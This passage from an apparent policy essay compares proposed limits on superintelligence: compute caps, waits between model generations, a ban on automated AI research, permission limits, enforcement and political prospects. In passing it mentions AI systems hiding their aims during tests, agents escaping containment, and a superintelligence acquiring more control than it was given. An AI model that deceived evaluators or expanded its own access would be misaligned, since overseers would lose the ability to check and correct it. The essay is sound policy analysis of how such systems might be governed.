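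Legislators could avoid much of this uncertainty by specifying which humans the AI is to be compared with. The standard "better than the best human specialists in most intellectual fields" is still hard to test, but it would not cover existing AI office assistants.

### A cap on computation

Aguirre would set an indefinite hard limit on the total computation used to train any one neural network. Such a limit is attractive because engineers can count operations. They plan a large training run in advance and pay for it, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until it exists.

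Aguirre suggests that about 10²⁵ operations may mark the boundary between AI that competes with ordinary people and AI that surpasses them. He compares this to a lump of uranium, which behaves very differently once it has more than a certain number of atoms. Uranium has a critical mass for well-understood physical reasons, but no one has found a comparable threshold for neural networks. By Aguirre's account, some systems had already used up to ten times as much computation without becoming superintelligent. Regulators could sensibly start paying attention at 10²⁵ operations, but the number is weak evidence of where the danger begins.

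A fixed cap on computation allows more capable AI as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halved every year, regulators would have to lower a cap of 10²⁵ operations to about 10²² after ten years and 10¹⁹ after twenty to hold ability constant.

Those caps would be very different to police. At an H100 chip's full speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the largest legal training runs would need:

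| Training run | Chips and time required |
|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 1,000 chips for about four months |
| 10²² operations | one chip for about four months |
| 10¹⁹ operations | one chip for less than three hours |

An inspector can find a thousand chips running for four months, but not one chip running for an afternoon. Actual improvement may be faster or slower than in this example, but METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that a company can speed up its progress without faster growth in training computation.

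The American bill deals with part of this problem by letting the head of the new department change the threshold each year. It also counts both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer could not avoid the threshold by switching between them. Aguirre points out that training takes considerably less computation if a developer starts from an existing model, either training it further or using it to teach a new one. A rule that counted only new computation would let a company reach the cap, stop, and then resume training, so the law would also have to count the computation used for any earlier models that a model was built from.

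Of the four systems, the theorem prover shows the main drawback of a cap. The cap would forbid it if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, even though it is harmless, but would allow a much more dangerous program trained with fewer. The safe superintelligence would also be legal only if its training stayed within the cap.

A training cap also does nothing about the million agents if the model they all run on is small enough, because the training computation counts once no matter how many copies run. Aguirre's second limit, on how fast a network may run, would help in his example of a chief executive whose staff work a hundred times as fast as he does, but it wouldn't stop the million agents either, since each could work at an ordinary human pace. Aguirre estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second to keep up with human thought, so a million such agents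 would need between one and ten million chips as fast as the H100. Nobody could hide that many, so governments could control large groups of agents by monitoring total computing power, even though a cap on each model would fail.

### A wait between generations

A limit on speed would let AI reach any level of capability, but not too quickly. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November 2026 essay. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

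Such a wait would slow progress most when the feedback loop is fastest. If designing and training a new model takes a year, a 90-day wait makes each generation about 25 percent longer. If AI researchers cut the work to ten days, the same wait makes each generation take a hundred days, so progress is a tenth as fast as it would otherwise be. However quickly the machines worked, there could be no more than about four generations a year with a 90-day wait, or six with a 60-day one. By Ord's theorem, this legal minimum on generation time would also rule out a singularity in the mathematical sense.

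A minimum wait between generations of AI would still allow an enormous rise in capability. In Solomonoff's example, computing speed rose two-millionfold in eight years even with at least three months between doublings. The wait might also be too short for researchers to understand and correct a serious failure before the next generation arrived.

The rule would depend on the words "much stronger", which need a measure and a threshold. If the threshold were a doubling in ability, a company could build eight models in a row, each 10 percent better than the last, and the eighth would be more than twice as good as the original without the company having to wait. Regulators could prevent this by measuring the total gain since the last wait.

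This rule would not affect the protein designer, and it would affect the theorem prover only if the company used it to improve AI. The million agents would have to wait if they did AI research and ran on a much stronger model than before. The safe superintelligence would be legal but would have to wait before working on a successor. The rule would therefore give people who want a principled limit only a delay.

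### A ban on AI doing AI research

A limit on method would interrupt recursive self-improvement, the loop in which AI systems build better AI systems. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar considered it critical that the American bill targets this loop.

ControlAI's draft works this idea out in most detail. It would make it a crime to pursue "automated AI research and development", which covers forming hypotheses, designing and training AI systems, creating training data, and designing the specialised chips that AI runs on. The ban applies when AI does a substantial part of this work with "material autonomy". That phrase has two conditions:

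1. The AI decides or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research.
2. No person specified or approved them before each material stage.

A researcher can therefore still use AI to write code or suggest experiments, as long as a person approves the plan at each stage. The draft's rules on precursor skills disregard human involvement that is only "nominal or perfunctory", but its rules on automated research contain no such phrase. A company could therefore meet the second condition by paying someone to approve hundreds of machine-written plans a day. Adding the phrase to the rules on automated research would close most of this gap, though inspectors would still have to judge how carefully anyone read the plans.

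The draft forbids pursuing this kind of automation as well as achieving it. A company that shared OpenAI's goal of building an AI researcher would probably break the law by doing a substantial part of that work in Britain, even if its system never succeeded.

For people who mainly fear an intelligence explosion, this is the most precisely targeted of the five limits. It would allow the protein designer and any theorem prover that works only on mathematics. It would stop the million agents from doing AI research on their own but would let them run a bank or an army. It would also let human researchers build a superintelligence step by step, whether or not it was safe, though it would probably delay them, perhaps for a long time, because people would have to do the work at their own pace.

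### Limits on what AI may do

Luuk explains his preference for restricting what AI systems may do and know, instead of their intelligence, with a simple formula. He scores an AI's intelligence (I), its relevant knowledge (K) and its control (C) from 0 to 1 and describes its competence, or power to affect the world, as

IKC + KC + C

Control here means the set of actions that the system can carry out with the permissions, tools and physical access it has. The first term is what the system can achieve by discovering new things, the second what it can achieve with existing know-how, and the third what it can do just by having access. The formula is the same as

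C(1 + K + IK)

Halving control therefore always halves competence, while halving intelligence reduces it much less, from 3 to 2.5 if all three scores are 1. Even a system with no intelligence would keep at least two-thirds of its competence, because someone with a simple program and access to the right switches can do a lot of damage.

The formula explains the proposal well but is a poor argument for it. Luuk calls it a minimal scheme that satisfies axioms he chose, so the importance of control follows from how he built it. It also treats control as given, though a superintelligence might use its intelligence to get more. Luuk would make that difficult by giving each system only the permissions its task requires, letting no person or program authorise a dangerous action alone, and requiring approval through separate hardware for some actions. Developers would also keep certain knowledge,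 such as how to make a weapon, out of the system's reach.

On the four test systems, this works better than any ceiling on capability. The theorem prover needs only to print proofs, so the rules would hardly affect it. The protein designer could design any molecule, but a person would have to approve it before a laboratory made it. The limits would apply to each of the million agents, however intelligent it was and whether or not a court considered them one system. The safe superintelligence could exist, but it would have only the powers that people chose to give it and could take back. That would suit someone who objects to handing over decisions but not to intelligence itself.

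This approach works only if the permissions hold. Protection is weaker in purely digital work, so Luuk wants designers to deliberately add physical steps. The Hugging Face incident shows that containment can already fail with agents far below superintelligence. Companies also have a strong reason to grant wide access, because an agent that can't send an email or change a file is of little use. Limits on powers are a convincing way to govern the million agents, but few people who fear losing control of a superintelligence would rely on them alone.

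### How the rules compare

The table shows whether each rule would restrict the four systems.

| Rule | Theorem prover | Protein designer | Million agents | Safe superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | No | No | Unclear | Until the public agrees |
| British draft, ban and precursor skills | No | Perhaps | If they count as one system | Yes |
| American bill, permanent ban | No | If it helps design weapons | If they count as one system | Yes |
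| Compute cap of 10²⁵ operations | If training exceeds the cap | If training exceeds the cap | If the shared model exceeds the cap | If training exceeds the cap |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | If it helps build stronger AI | No | If they do AI research | A delay before it works on a successor |
| Ban on automated AI research | If it designs AI by itself | No | If they do AI research by themselves | It may not build a successor by itself |
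| Limits on powers | Hardly | It may design but not manufacture | Yes | It may exist with limited powers |

No single rule covers every dangerous system and exempts every harmless one, so it makes sense to combine rules, as both bills do. The British draft adds compulsory records of computing power and a ban on automated research to its ban on superintelligence. The American one adds a pause and a system of federal approval. A drawback of combining rules is that a developer must satisfy all of them at once, and each may forbid something harmless that the others would allow.

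### How a breach would come to light

Computing power is the easiest thing to monitor. Under ControlAI's draft, the largest suppliers would have to record who uses their computing capacity, how much and, if known, for what purpose. Suppliers of any size would have to report customers they suspected of breaking the law. These records would show a very large training run or a million agents, but not whether the agents were answering customers' questions or designing their successors.

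To find out, someone has to look inside the company. The draft lets inspectors enter business premises, copy records, test AI systems and forbid the company to watch or record the tests. Keeping the tests secret is a good precaution because a company that knew the questions could train its model to give the right answers, but it does not solve the harder problem of a system that hides its aims during tests. For the ban on automated research, inspectors would need logs showing who proposed and who approved each experiment. Amodei's plan would place outside evaluators inside the companies, who could check these logs every day instead of once a year.

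Employees may be the best source of information, since a secret project needs many people who know about it. The draft would protect whistleblowers and reduce the liability of companies that report their own accidents. Under the American bill, ordinary employees who take part in a breach could face a ten-year ban from the industry, according to The Standard and HK01. The ban might deter people from joining an illegal project, but without strong protection for informants it could also deter participants from reporting it.

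The British draft would not let inspectors enter private homes. This exemption protects people from the kind of surveillance that makes a permanent ban dangerous, and it barely weakens enforcement as long as training takes a thousand chips. If one chip at home were ever enough, governments would have to give up either the exemption or the ban.

Discovering a breach helps only if someone can stop it in time. The British minister could order a company to halt an activity for up to six months, even if it had broken no law, and could renew the order by giving Parliament reasons. The proposed American department could order a company to disconnect a system from the internet or make it inoperative, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate, and people responsible for a reckless breach could go to prison for up to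 20 years. Such penalties would probably deter a company that expected to survive and make money, but they would be much less effective against a government or anyone who thought the machine would put them beyond the reach of the law.

Neither law would apply worldwide. The British draft covers work only if a substantial part of it happens in Britain, so a company could move its researchers abroad. Both proposals would therefore commit their governments to seeking an international ban, and the British one would require ministers to hold at least two international meetings a year on the subject. A treaty would also need inspections, and Representative Ro Khanna has called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

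### Political prospects

The British bill comes from a campaign group and the lawmakers who support it, not the government. Such bills seldom become law unless ministers give them parliamentary time. Supporters present the bill as a matter of national security. One of them, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, told colleagues that a superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". This argument may appeal to people with little interest in the philosophy of AI, and it explains why the definition refers to the army and the police.

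In September, when Republicans controlled Congress, the American bill was unlikely to pass, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Several employees of AI companies still endorsed it. One of them, the OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

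The odds have improved somewhat since then. HK01 reports that the Democrats won both chambers in the elections of 3 November, and the next day Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original backers, urged the party to put a pause and a ban at the top of its agenda. But both versions are still in committee and will expire when this Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. President Trump told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence." He could veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

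Some people who want stricter rules for AI also oppose the bill. Responding to the first announcement in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supported a federal AI agency and perhaps a pause of some years, but rejected a permanent ban by one country alone. Roll Call reports that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but asked for a more measured approach. A conditional limit might win over critics like these. Replacing the permanent ban with the Statement's two conditions would keep superintelligence illegal for now, but allow the ban to end if the danger passed.

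The pacing proposals have powerful supporters in the industry, but they too face resistance from President Trump. The Los Angeles Times notes that his resistance to more oversight has put him at odds with Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. An executive order also rules out compulsory licences for new models, according to The Standard. Compute caps as strict as Aguirre's have no comparable backing, though the American pause uses the 10²⁵ operations figure he singled out.

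No bill is dedicated to limits on powers, but these limits may need the least new law. Forkast reports that all G20 members endorsed principles in September that advise against creating special regulators for AI and favour each sector's existing rules. Without having to define superintelligence, a banking regulator could decide which payments an agent may make, and a medicines regulator could require a person to approve every AI-designed molecule before a factory produces it.
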